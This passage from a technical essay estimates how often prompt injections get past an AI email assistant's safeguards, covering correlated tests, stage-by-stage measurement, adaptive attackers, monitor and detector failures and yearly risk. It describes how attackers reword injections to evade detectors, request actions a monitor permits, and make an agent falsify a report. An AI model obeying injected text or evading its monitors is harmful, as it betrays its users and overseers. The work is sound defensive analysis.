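The value of 0.3 is an assumption, but researchers have measured similar correlations in other work with language models. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models mention by name, collected 2,400 answers, 20 for each prompt. Answers to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.258, which reduced the effective sample size to 407.

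The table divides 3,000 trials in different ways, keeping ρ at 0.3.

| Different attacks | Paraphrases of each | Effective sample size | Upper bound if none succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 | 309 | 0.96% |
| 300 | 10 | 811 | 0.37% |
| 1,000 | 3 | 1,875 | 0.16% |
| 3,000 | 1 | 3,000 | 0.10% |

With only 100 attacks, the effective sample size can never exceed 100/0.3, or 333, however many paraphrases the tester adds.

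The effective sample size is an approximation, because its formula describes the variance of an average rather than the chance of seeing no successes. If the success rates of the 100 attacks followed a beta distribution with the same correlation, a test with no successes would give a bound of about 0.45%. That is half the bound in the table but more than four times the bound from 3,000 independent trials.

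A test in which every attack fails can't be used to estimate ρ, because its results don't vary. The tester has to estimate ρ from a test with some successes, such as the same attacks on the agent with its monitor switched off. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains how to calculate standard errors for grouped questions, and *PACE* (2026), which tests a defence against prompt injection, redraws whole tasks at random when several attacks share one. Both methods need some successes. If every group has the same result, redrawing the groups produces an interval of zero width, and *Cortex* (2026) warns that this is not evidence that the uncertainty is zero.

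### Testing one stage at a time

On the email assistant's text route, each safeguard fails often enough to measure. A tester can therefore run each one on the cases that the previous one let through, instead of waiting for injections to get through the whole agent. The counts below are invented, but they follow the rates assumed earlier for safeguards that tend to fail together.

| Stage | Tests | Failures | Failure rate |
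|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantined model reads injected emails | 2,000 | 200 | 10% |
| Filter reads the 200 compromised answers | 200 | 97 | 48.5% |
| Planner reads the 97 answers that the filter missed, five times each | 485 | 291 | 60% |
| Monitor checks the 291 harmful calls that result | 291 | 15 | 5.2% |

The tester saves each compromised answer exactly as the quarantined model wrote it and passes it to the filter. The tester then runs the planner five times on each answer the filter misses, because the planner's output is partly random. Multiplying the four rates gives 0.0015, or about one harmful action per 670 injected emails.

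Testing stage by stage takes fewer trials because the four safeguards don't all have to fail in a single run. Sending the same 2,000 emails through the complete agent would produce about three harmful actions, and producing 15 would take about 10,000 emails. The stage-by-stage method reaches 15 with 2,976 tests, most of which involve only one component.

It also preserves the dependence between safeguards, because each one receives only the cases that got past the previous one. Multiplying the original tree's figures, which assumed independence, would give 0.0001, 15 times too low.

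Bhagwatkar and colleagues' filter removes injections from a tool's output before the agent reads it, and they report that it misses 0.47% of attacks. Without the filter, attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 57.7% of the time. Multiplying the two rates gives an estimated attack success rate of 0.27% with the filter, but only if the injections it misses are as likely to persuade the agent as the rest. In a stage-by-stage test, researchers would give the agent the missed injections and count how many it follows.

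#### How the errors accumulate

When the estimates for the stages are independent, their squared relative errors add up approximately:

(relative error of the product)² ≈ Σᵢ (1 − pᵢ)/kᵢ,

where pᵢ is the failure rate at stage i and kᵢ is the number of failures the tester saw there. For the table, the relative standard error is 27%, which gives a 95% interval from about 0.0009 to 0.0026. The monitor accounts for 85% of the squared error because it failed only 15 times, so extra tests of the monitor would improve the estimate most.

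This interval may be too narrow because the planner runs repeatedly on the same answers. If each compromised answer leads to the same call every time, the 15 admitted calls come from only three answers, and the test is no more informative than 2,000 runs of the complete agent. The tester can reduce this problem by varying the user's task and contacts between runs, as long as the variations resemble real use.

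A stage with no observed failures still gives a useful bound. If the monitor had refused all 291 calls, the upper bound on its failure rate would be 1.0%, and multiplying that by the other three rates would give 0.03% for the route. Allowing for uncertainty in all four stages would raise this to about 0.06%. Testing the complete agent on 2,000 emails with no failures would give an upper bound of 0.15%.

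Systematic errors multiply too. If a flaw in the test makes the rate at each of four stages 20% too low, the product is 59% too low. For instance, the planner might behave differently in the test because it lacks the conversation history it would have in real use. Running the complete agent on some of the emails can reveal such problems. If the stage rates imply three harmful actions in 2,000 runs and the agent takes a dozen, the test has missed a route or a factor that the stages share.

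### From a hundred attempts to a thousand

If an attack has a 0.25% chance of success on each independent attempt, 1,000 attempts succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.9975¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 92%. This calculation assumes that every target is equally vulnerable, but in practice attacks will succeed more easily with some users' agents, tasks and attacker goals than with others.

A beta distribution can describe how the success rate varies between targets. Its two parameters are now α and β, and the average success rate is α/(α + β). The probability that N attempts on one randomly chosen target all fail is

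Γ(α + β) Γ(β + N) / (Γ(β) Γ(α + β + N)),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. In the table, α is 0.1 and β is 39.9, which keeps the average success rate at 0.25%.

| Attempts on one target | At least one success, equal targets | At least one success, varied targets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25% | 0.25% |
| 10 | 2.5% | 2.2% |
| 100 | 22% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 92% | 28% |
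| 10,000 | Almost 100% | 43% |

When targets vary, half of them have a success rate below about 0.0015% per attempt, so even 1,000 attempts against one of these rarely produce a success. A few vulnerable targets account for most of the average success rate.

The variation protects a typical target but doesn't stop an attacker who can choose among many. An attacker who makes one attempt on each of 1,000 randomly chosen targets has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once, whether or not the targets differ. The 28% figure is therefore little reassurance to a company that runs thousands of assistants.

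#### How well the extrapolation works

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use this model to predict the result of many attempts from a smaller number. Their method, SABER, begins with n attempts on each target and counts the successes. It then finds the α and β that make those counts most likely. For large N, the share of targets that resist every attempt shrinks in proportion to N^(−α), so the preferred version of the method starts from the measured result and extends it:

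ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α.

ASR@N is the share of targets on which at least one of N attempts succeeds. If α is 0.1, 79% of the targets that resist N attempts also resist 10N attempts.

Feng and colleagues tested the method on jailbreaks, using 159 harmful requests and all 12 combinations of three attack methods, two models and two graders. They made 100 attempts per request and predicted the success rate after 1,000. The predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average. A simpler method, which assumes that each request's true success rate equals its observed rate, was off by 12.04 points. It therefore predicts that a request with no successes in 100 attempts will never succeed, and it did not overestimate the true rate in any of the 12 combinations.

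SABER also underestimated the success rate in nine of the 12 combinations, by at most 6 points. Its predictions of how many attempts an attacker would need to succeed on 95% of requests were less accurate. In one case, it predicted 382 when the true number was 320.

The number of attempts can also change which attack looks more dangerous. Against GPT-4.1-mini, randomly changing letters and capitals in a request worked less often on the first attempt than a model trained to write attacks, but had a higher success rate within 15 attempts.

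These results support the method for attacks that succeed fairly often. In all 12 combinations, at least 72% of requests produced a success within 1,000 attempts. The method can't estimate α for an isolated agent that has resisted every attack, because all the success counts are zero. Even with a few successes, a small error in α matters in a long extrapolation. If attacks succeed against 12% of targets within 100 attempts, the formula predicts 44% within 10,000 attempts if α is 0.1 and 65% if it is 0.2. The model also assumes that every attempt on a given target is equally likely to succeed, so it doesn't describe an attacker who learns from each failure.

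### Attacks that never arrive and successes that never happened

All these calculations assume that every attack reached the agent and that the tester labelled every result correctly. Shaw (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, found that one prompt injection benchmark met neither assumption. The test program inserted an attack only if a description of its location exactly matched one of four phrases. As a result, 39 of the 43 attacks never reached the agent, but the program still counted them as trials.

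An error like this can make a test with no successful attacks almost uninformative. The upper bound on the success rate would be 6.7% after 43 independent trials, but it is 53% after the four that actually took place. Runs that crash or time out cause the same problem if the tester counts them as attacks the agent resisted. *PACE* reports the rate of these technical failures separately and leaves a result out of its main table if that rate exceeds 5%.

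The benchmark's grader erred in the opposite direction, recording a success whenever the agent used a tool that the attacker wanted, even if the user's own task required that tool. Shaw rescored 258 recorded runs by also checking the values the agent passed to the tool, and the attack success rate fell from 21.7% to 1.2%. For one small model, the original benchmark had reported a rate of 62.8%, but on the repaired version no attack succeeded in 43 cases, although the model had read the injected text in 41 of them. Shaw doesn't conclude that the model is safe, because the attacks were fixed in advance and 0 out of 43 still allows a rate of up to 8.2% on the Wilson interval. One independent researcher did the audit, and it covers one benchmark.

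Bhagwatkar and colleagues found a similar fault in another benchmark, Agent Security Bench, which added the attacker's tools to the agent's selection and counted any use of them as a successful attack. When they let the agent select its own tools, the attack success rate fell from 73.6% to 9.25%.

An agent can also score zero because it does nothing. *Render Before Reading* (2026) reports no successful attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 under AgentDojo's default instructions. The agent had often put off financial actions because the request lacked details, so the researchers told it to act without asking for clarification. The paper's strict measure counts an attack only if the agent completes the attacker's goal, while its relaxed measure also counts attempts with wrong or missing details. The relaxed measure is better suited to estimating deviation, since the reference agent would not have attempted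 even a failed theft.

#### Missed successes

When successes are rare, a tester can read every run the grader flags and rule out false alarms. Missed successes are harder to find among thousands of apparently clean runs. If the grader detects a share s of real successes and flags no runs, the upper bound on the true rate is the usual bound divided by s. With a grader that detects 80% of successes, bounding the rate below 0.01% takes about 37,400 clean trials instead of 30,000. A tester can estimate s by mixing recordings of known successes into the runs and counting how many the grader flags.

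Language models used as graders also add random variation. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) had such graders assess each jailbreak ten times. With the graders' randomness set to zero, the verdicts never changed. At a high setting, the share of jailbreaks labelled harmful all ten times fell by 15 to 54 percentage points. The largest drop, from 86% to 32%, was for an attack that works through a gradual conversation.

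Monteuuis and colleagues recommend counting an attack as successful only if several verdicts in a row agree, which removes lucky successes from comparisons of attacks. When estimating residual risk, that rule can miss real successes. If a grader correctly identifies a real success 90% of the time and its verdicts are independent, it will do so ten times in a row only 35% of the time. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) finds that one model's repeated verdicts on an item are correlated, so the design effect applies to them as well and each repeat adds less information than an independent verdict would.

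Repeating the attack itself can change the result even more. When Monteuuis and colleagues reran attacks with different random seeds, most success rates varied by up to 20 percentage points, and one varied by 50. Their test had only ten prompts, so a single changed result moved the rate by 10 points. For a fixed number of runs, a tester who wants the average rate across attacks should usually try more attacks once each rather than repeat a few. Repeated runs are still needed to estimate how much the success rate varies between targets, because the extrapolation to many attempts depends on that variation.

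## What does an attacker who adapts do to the estimate?

The parts in an engineer's fault tree mostly fail by accident, but a prompt injection attacker wants the safeguards to fail and can keep changing the email until they do. A miss rate measured on a fixed set of attacks may therefore be a poor predictor of whether the safeguards will miss the email the attacker finally sends, or of the route that email takes.

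### Averages and worst cases

In the earlier example with hard and easy emails, a safeguard misses 10% of all emails but 70% of the hard ones. An attacker who learns what makes an email hard will send only hard ones. Two such safeguards will then both miss 49% of the emails instead of 5%, although neither safeguard has changed. If θ(x) is the chance that a safeguard misses email x, a test on a fixed set estimates the average of θ(x), while an attacker searches for the x with the highest θ(x). Attackers can also choose among routes, and target a choice from a list if that is easier to corrupt than a summary.

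Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, got past twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of them more than 90% of the time, although most had shown attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. In *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops* (2026), firmer instructions to the model cut the success rate of injections from 61% to 14%. One attack written to anticipate those instructions raised it to 43%, but another raised it only to 22%, so how much an attacker gains from knowing the defence varies.

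Researchers disagree about what to measure instead. Nasr and colleagues want to test whether a defence works against the strongest possible attacker, with no artificial limit on computing power, and explicitly not how hard it is to break. By that standard, a success rate per email has little to do with security. Google DeepMind (2025) accepts that no model is completely immune and aims to make attacks "much harder, costlier, and more complex", which requires measuring how difficult they are.

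### Rates for a stated attacker

One reply to the objection is to state which attacker and how much effort each rate assumes. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) does this for 100 invented scenarios. The attacker was a group of AI agents that shared what they learned. It succeeded if the target model called a tool unrelated to the user's request, with the details the attacker wanted. The table shows the share of scenarios in which it succeeded against two of Google's models.

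| Attacking model | Attempts allowed per scenario | Success against Gemini 3.8 Flash | Success against Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 150 | 24% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 150 | 23% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 150 | 27% | 0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 150 | 66% | 13% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 320 | 90% | 34% |

A tester with only the three weaker attackers would have seen no successes against Gemini 4 Argon. With 100 independent scenarios, that result would put the 95% upper bound on the success rate at 3.0%, but the strongest attacker succeeded in 13% of scenarios with the same number of attempts. The bound accounts only for chance in the choice of scenarios, so a stronger attacker can exceed it.

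When the Gemini 3.8 Flash attacker could read Gemini 4 Argon's reasoning, its success rate rose from 0% to 8%. The strongest attacker succeeded against Gemini 3.8 Flash in 65% of scenarios when it started each one with no record of what had worked before, and in 95% when it could carry successful strategies over from earlier ones. This learning also violates the assumption that the scenarios are independent trials.

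These rates come from models without isolation and with Google's external defences switched off. For an isolated agent, they are evidence about whether the model obeys an injection, which is only one basic event in the tree.

Some developers now publish attack success rates by number of attempts. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes a benchmark in which attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time on one attempt and 2.0% within 15, compared with 20.0% within 15 for GPT-5.6 Sol. More attempts can raise the success rate sharply. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attacks on the older Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time on the first attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100.

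The success rate also depends on the route the attacker uses. VentureBeat reports that an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. In a graphical interface without added safeguards, it succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. Even if a test covers the right route and records no successes, its result applies only to the attackers tested. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successes in 129 browser scenarios, which gives an upper bound of 2.3% on the success rate for those attackers but not for stronger ones.

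### What a first success costs

A second reply is to measure security by how many attempts an attacker needs. If every attempt has the same chance p of success, the first success takes 1/p attempts on average. For the email assistant's original total of 0.0011, that is about 900 emails.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts and succeeded 8,648 times, or about once in 31 attempts. Success rates across the 13 models ranged from 0.5%, or about one success in 200 attempts, to 8.5%, or about one in 12. These rates are averages over everyone's attempts, including those of people who had already found an attack that worked, so they don't measure how many attempts a first success takes.

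Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, counted attempts up to the first serious success. Their automated attacker wrote to a model as a user and tried to extract secrets from its instructions, so this was not prompt injection by a third party. The five defences that relied on a model failed after 39 to 277 rounds of ten attempts each, or roughly 390 to 2,770 attempts. Most attempts achieved almost nothing before one suddenly revealed the secrets. In a shorter test of 25 rounds, the attacker did not fully compromise any of the five, but all had begun to leak, with severity scores from 0.05 to 0.7 on a scale of 0 to 1.

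A filter written in ordinary code blocked any answer containing text from the secret instructions, and it let through no leaks in a reported 15,000 attacks. The test partly guaranteed this result, because the scorer looked for exact copies of much the same text, so both could have missed a secret in altered form. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells tools for verifying such defences.

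High cost protects an agent if attempts are expensive or if failed ones get the attacker blocked. Suppose each failed email leads to a block with probability d. The chance of a success before the block is

p / (p + d(1 − p)).

With p at 0.0011, this is about 10% if d is 1%, and 1.1% if d is 10%. But an attacker who can run a similar agent can practise on it, where nobody will block the failures, and then send only the email that worked. The competition results suggest that this is realistic, because attacks that beat the most robust models also worked on other models in 44% to 81% of cases. An attacker can therefore search once and use the result against thousands of people.

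### Assuming that the models have already failed

The third reply is to set a component's failure probability to 1 and calculate what the remaining safeguards would still prevent, so the analyst doesn't have to predict the attacker's skill. Willison's pattern already treats the quarantined model this way, and the analyst can make the same assumption about the filter and the planner.

| Components assumed to fail every time | Text route | Typed route | Total |
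|---|---|---|---|
| None (original tree) | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.0011 |
| Quarantined model | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.051 |
| Quarantined model and filter | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.060 |
| Quarantined model, filter and planner | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The bypass route never contributes more than 0.000025. In the last row, the total is about 90 times the original figure and depends almost entirely on the probability that the monitor admits a harmful call and the share of wrong choices that lead to a harmful permitted action. Each of these inputs has an invented value of 0.05.

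Even 0.10 can be too low for an attacker who chooses which action to request. A monitor made of ordinary code always returns the same result for the same call in the same context. A miss rate of 0.05 can therefore mean that it blocks 19 of 20 kinds of harmful call and always allows the twentieth. An injection that requests one of the 20 at random gets through 5% of the time, but an attacker who knows the policy will request the twentieth and get through every time.

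The typed route is similar if the 0.05 describes options within one task. If one option on a list of 20 releases a payment, an attacker who controls the quarantined model will make it return that option. The figure would remain 0.05 if it meant that 5% of the user's tasks contain a harmful branch and the attacker could not influence or predict which task the assistant was doing.

For an attacker who controls every model but not the user's tasks, the bound is therefore a count of tasks:

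P(harmful deviation) ≤ Σₜ P(t) × H(t),

where P(t) is the share of the agent's work made up of task t, and H(t) is 1 if the plan and the monitor together permit at least one harmful action during that task, and 0 otherwise. Replacing H(t) with the severity of the worst permitted action gives a bound on average harm. In principle, a developer can calculate both from logged tasks, plans and policies without running any attack. If the agent lets its planner invent new steps after reading untrusted text, the set of permitted actions is everything the monitor would allow and not just what the original plan contained.

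### Two small models behind a monitor

Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, ran this kind of test with real models and in simulation. Their agent had 12 tools and 13 tasks, some of them set in an industrial plant. One model read untrusted text directly and proposed tool calls, so the setup resembles the email assistant's bypass route. The strictest monitor was task-bound, meaning it allowed only what the user's particular request called for. It also restricted where confidential data could go.

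The real runs used two small open models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, with 156 attack episodes for each defence. Behind the task-bound monitor, the 1.5B model proposed the attacker's call in 64% of episodes, and the monitor admitted it in 1.3% of episodes. For the 7B model, the figures were 84% and 7.7%. Dividing admitted calls by proposed calls gives the monitor a miss rate of about 2% with the smaller model and 9% with the larger one. The 5% in the email tree is between the two.

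All 14 successes came from one of the thirteen tasks, in which the agent had permission to write a report on a pressure reading and the injection made it write a false one. If the episodes were spread evenly, each model ran each task 12 times, so the larger model falsified the report every time and the smaller one did so twice. An attacker who could pick that task would then have succeeded against the larger model every time, compared with an average of 7.7% across all thirteen tasks.

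The monitor's perfect record on the other tasks is limited evidence of security, because its permissions matched the list of authorised actions that the grader used. The grader also counted a report as false only if it contained the attacker's exact phrase, so it missed paraphrases. All the attacks were fixed in advance, and Aljumaily and colleagues don't claim the results hold for larger models.

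### What the simulation adds

The simulation used working code for the tools and monitors but replaced the language model with a formula, so it could cover attackers that the real runs did not include. A fully compromised model, which always obeyed and tried every attack available, succeeded in 23.1% of episodes behind the task-bound monitor. None of these successes was severe, and the average harm was 0.69 on a scale of 0 to 10.

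The formula for the bound would give those two figures if three of the 13 tasks permitted a harmful action of severity 3, since 3/13 is 23.1% and 9/13 is 0.69. The severity is low because Aljumaily and colleagues gave each tool one harm rating, so a false pressure report scores 3 like any other written file. They acknowledge that an operator might rate false content higher, and someone who runs a plant based on that report presumably would.

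The simulation also shows that fixed attacks can fail to reveal differences between monitors. Two weaker monitors checked the details of each call, one naively and one with hardened code. Both let through about 15% of attacks when attackers did not vary the form of their requests. When the attacker varied the form over up to 25 attempts, the naive monitor failed 85% of the time and the hardened one 31%. The real runs used only fixed attacks, and they also showed little difference between the two. The naive monitor let through 10% and 21% of attacks with the two models, and the hardened one 9% and 22%.

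Human approval alone was weak protection. In the simulation, a compromised model that kept sending requests to a human reviewer, with no monitor in place, eventually got a severe action approved in every episode. Limiting the model to one request per episode reduced this to 17% of episodes. With the task-bound monitor in place, adding human review of actions that followed untrusted input cut the compromised model's success rate from 23.1% to 8.7%. The reviewers were simulated, and Aljumaily and colleagues assumed their rates of error and fatigue.

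#### Where the real models disagreed with the formula

The formula assumed that a model obeys more often as attacks get stronger. In a separate test of the smaller model, obedience across six supposed levels of strength was 4%, 21%, 50%, 4%, 0% and 4%. The levels were different kinds of attack, not points on one scale. The formula also assumed that a defensive prompt helps considerably, but the prompt made no detectable difference in that test.

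The most important contradiction between the simulation and the real tests is about the effect of repeated attempts. In the simulation, every defence that relied on a model eventually failed against an adaptive attacker, because Aljumaily and colleagues assumed that such defences weaken with each attempt. Marking up untrusted text and adding a detector did much better in the real tests. From those results, they estimate that an attacker with ten attempts would succeed 38% of the time against the smaller model and never against the larger one. The tests included no attacker who optimised against the detector, so the assumption could still hold for one, but the simulated 100% failure rate comes from that assumption rather than from measurement.

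The bound from the compromised model still holds despite these contradictions because it does not use the formula for obedience. But it depends on the policy being complete. When each of the monitor's rules had an 80% chance of being present, the simulated average harm rose from 0.69 to 1.62.

### Other monitors under test

Few studies have tested monitors against attackers who know about them. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) tested Progent, a monitor whose rules a language model writes and updates. Attacks on an agent running Qwen2.5-7B succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it. An attack designed to mislead the model that writes the rules succeeded less often, 2.6% of the time. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that making the injected request look harmless to that model also made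 it less persuasive to the agent.

That is encouraging, but the test was small and hasn't been peer reviewed. A security company ran it on one weak model with one attack template. In one of the test's three workplaces, no attack succeeded even without a defence. Progent also reduced the share of tasks that the agent completed under attack from 45% to 27%.

*INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark paper on prompt injection in agents, adapted two monitors to an agent that runs shell commands and tested each with five models. One monitor was based on CaMeL's central idea. In nine of the ten comparisons, the interval for the attack success rate overlapped with the undefended agent's. The paper applies this finding only to its own adaptations, which left out most of CaMeL. A developer who builds a partial version should therefore measure its miss rate before entering a value as low as 0.05 in a tree.

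### Detectors that miss with confidence

Filters raise another problem because many of them give each text a score between 0 and 1 that looks like a ready-made probability. The score is the filter's estimate of the chance that the text is an attack. Scores are calibrated if they match how often the texts are attacks. For example, about 10% of the texts that score 0.10 should be attacks.

*Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) tested whether three released detectors stay calibrated when the attacks change. It set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts in one collection, then kept that threshold for other kinds of attack. The table shows the share of attacks each detector missed.

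| Kind of attack | ProtectAI-v2 | Prompt-Guard-2, larger | Prompt-Guard-2, smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompts, from the original collection | 55% | 53% | 84% |
| Jailbreaks | 14% | 1% | 8% |
| Harmful content injected into documents | 65% | 22% | 90% |
| Harmless-looking instructions injected into documents | 69% | 69% | 97% |

The detectors gave the attacks they missed an average score of about 0.01 or less. All the thresholds were below 0.03, so any missed attack had to score low, but Biswas confirmed that most scored well below the threshold. Sending uncertain cases to a person would not help much, because the missed attacks don't look uncertain.

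The usual measure of calibration can hide this because it averages the gap between scores and reality over all texts, most of which are harmless. When the larger Prompt-Guard-2 was tested on harmful content in documents, the average gap was 0.062, which looks good, but the gap on the attacks alone was 0.907. Only 60 of the 838 texts were attacks, so even a complete failure on them could add no more than about 0.07 to the average. Attacks are much rarer in real use, so they would add even less.

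With the threshold reset for documents at the same 1% rate of false alarms, the detectors still missed 68% to 100% of the attacks in documents. If the email assistant's filter missed 97% of injections instead of 10%, the total in the original tree would rise from 0.0011 to 0.0020. It would not rise further because the typed route doesn't pass through the filter.

Biswas also had a language model reword 91 injections to lower the detectors' scores. The larger Prompt-Guard-2 then missed 99% of them, up from 59%, but the share that worked on a target model fell from 38% to 15%. Before rewording, 23% of a larger set of 210 attacks had both got past this detector and worked on the same model. The comparison is rough because the two sets differ, but it suggests the attacker gained nothing overall by optimising against the detector alone. Narisetty and colleagues' adaptive attack may have failed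 for a similar reason.

This trade-off makes the assumed-compromise bound pessimistic. If θ₁(x) and θ₂(x) are the chances that injection x defeats two successive safeguards, the second chance being conditional on the first failure, then

max θ₁(x)θ₂(x) ≤ max θ₁(x) × max θ₂(x).

The two sides are equal only if the same injection is the best against both safeguards. For Biswas's attacks, multiplying the highest miss rate by the highest success rate gives 38%, while the reworded attacks achieved 15%. Biswas expects a stronger rewriter to exceed 15%, so an analyst shouldn't use that figure as an upper limit.

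### When a probability is meaningful

A probability is meaningful when something outside the attacker's control varies, such as the user's next task or the randomness in a model's output. It is also meaningful for a defined group of attackers, such as people who send the same injection to everyone and never see the result. It stops being meaningful when the attacker can find out in advance which case will succeed. Only some of the inputs to the email tree are meaningful probabilities by these criteria.

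| Basic event | Figure to use against an adaptive attacker |
|---|---|
| Quarantined model obeys, or returns a wrong choice | A rate for a stated attacker and number of attempts, or 1 for a bound |
| Filter misses the injection | The same, measured on attacks aimed at the whole agent |
| Planner follows the injection | The same |
| Monitor admits the call | Yes or no for each harmful action, assuming that the attacker requests an admitted one |
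| Choice leads to a harmful permitted action | The share of tasks that contain a harmful branch, or 1 if the attacker can choose the task |
| Raw text reaches the planner | A probability across deployments, or 1 for an attacker who can find the misconfigured ones |

Nasr and colleagues are right that a rate from fixed attacks doesn't establish security against a determined attacker. But most of the attacks an email assistant receives may come from less determined attackers, and a bound calculated as if an expert wrote every hostile email would greatly overstate the number of harmful actions. An analyst needs both figures, clearly labelled. For the email assistant, the figures are 0.0011 to 0.0025 for attacks like those in the test, depending on how strongly the safeguards' failures are correlated, and 0.10 or more for an attacker who has defeated all the models.

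Halving the filter's miss rate lowers the first figure but leaves the second at 0.10, because that bound is already calculated as if the filter fails. Removing harmful options from a list, or harmful actions from those the monitor's policy allows, lowers both figures.

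## What data would calibrate a yearly risk figure?

The email tree gives the probability that one injected email causes a harmful deviation. To decide whether to deploy the assistant, a company needs to know how much harm to expect in a year, which requires three more quantities:

yearly risk = untrusted inputs per year × share that carry an injection × probability of the top event × severity.

Suppose the assistant reads 20,000 emails a year and 1 in 1,000 carries an injection, so 20 injected emails arrive. At the original tree's rate of 0.0011 harmful deviations per injected email, the assistant would cause about 0.02 a year, or one every 45 years. At 0.0025, the rate for safeguards whose failures are correlated, it would cause 0.05 a year, or one every 20 years. If the average harmful deviation costs $2,000, the expected loss is about $44 to $100 a year. Losses from ordinary fraud, which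 the reference agent would also fall for, are additional.

Both results assume that every injection resembles those in the tests. If one of the 20 injections comes from an attacker who has defeated all the models, its probability of causing harm is at least 0.10. The total is then at least 19 × 0.0025 + 0.10, or about 0.15 a year, and that one injection accounts for about two-thirds of it. An analyst should therefore estimate the number of injections separately for each kind of attacker.

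A company with 1,000 such assistants would expect 22 to 50 events a year. But attackers often send the same email to many people, so the company might have several quiet years and then dozens of events in one morning.

### Carrying the ranges through

None of the inputs is known exactly, so, as with the tree alone, an analyst can run a simulation that draws each input at random from its plausible range and repeats the calculation, perhaps 100,000 times. The median is the central estimate, and the 5th and 95th percentiles give a 90% range. A fuller version also draws the probabilities of the tree's basic events and recalculates the tree each time. The monitor's miss rate appears on two routes, but it is the same unknown number on both, so each repetition draws it only once.

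The ranges below are invented.

| Input | Median | 90% range | Contribution to the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails per year | 20,000 | 16,700 to 24,000 | Under 1% |
| Share that carry an injection | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 | 77% |
| Harmful deviations per injected email | 0.0025 | 0.0005 to 0.0125 | 22% |

If each input follows a lognormal distribution, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve, their product does too, so the simulation's result can be calculated exactly. The median is 0.05 events a year, with a 90% range from 0.0017 to 1.5.

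The share of emails that carry an injection contributes the most uncertainty to the yearly risk figure. Learning that share to within a factor of two would narrow the figure to between 0.009 and 0.29 events a year, while knowing the tree perfectly would narrow it only to between 0.0025 and 1.0. So a company that has tested its agent even roughly would learn more about its yearly risk by counting the injections in its own mail than by running more tests.

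The simulated results average about 0.43 events a year, more than eight times the median, because a few draws have a very high share of injected emails. Expected loss depends on the average, so an analyst who multiplies the medians will underestimate it. Adding a severity of $200 to $20,000 per event widens the 90% range for the yearly loss to between about $2 and $6,000. The share of injected emails still contributes the most uncertainty, at 53%, followed by severity at 31%.

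### How often injections arrive

Public data on email show how easily a detection rule can overcount injections. Microsoft (2026) wrote a rule for "ASCII smuggling", in which an attacker hides instructions in characters that people can't see but a language model can read. The first version repeatedly matched emails containing the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales, which use the same characters. After Microsoft excluded those emojis, most of the remaining hits were harmless messages from security software, mailbox providers and researchers.

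On February 9, 2026, daily hits jumped from about 21,000 to more than 1.3 million. The messages Microsoft sampled were phishing emails about business loans, and the sender had put an invisible character inside words such as "funding" to get past spam filters. They contained no instructions to an AI system. Counting every hit as an injection would have raised the estimated share about sixtyfold overnight.

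Microsoft (2026) also describes links that open an AI assistant with a prompt already filled in. Some of these prompts try to make the assistant remember a company as a trusted source. Microsoft reviewed 60 days of AI-related links from email traffic and found 50 distinct prompts of this kind, from 31 companies. This figure counts distinct prompts rather than emails, so it doesn't give the share of emails that contain one. The attack also bypasses the quarantined model, because the user clicks the link and the prompt arrives as the user's own message.

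Secondary reports can misstate even these counts. The OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), an AI-generated summary in an incident database, attributes the attempts to more than 50 companies, but that figure appears to be the number of prompts.

#### Injections on web pages

Web crawl data can be used to estimate how common injections are, because the number of pages searched is known. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* searched 1.2 billion addresses from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases that suggest an injection. After checking the matches, the researchers confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. This is probably an undercount, because a search for known phrases misses unusual wording.

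Most of these injections would not harm an agent's user. The researchers added cases from two other search services, for a total of 15,387, and sorted them by purpose. Many are meant to make the model produce nonsense, stop it from reusing the page or expose automated visitors. Only 157 are meant to make it run a destructive command or do something similar, and 13 are meant to extract secrets. If the same proportion held across Common Crawl, roughly one page in 11 million would carry an injection of these two kinds. The share an analyst enters therefore has to match the harm in the top event. For a shopping assistant, for instance, the analyst would also need to count the 1,521 injections that promote a product, source or person.

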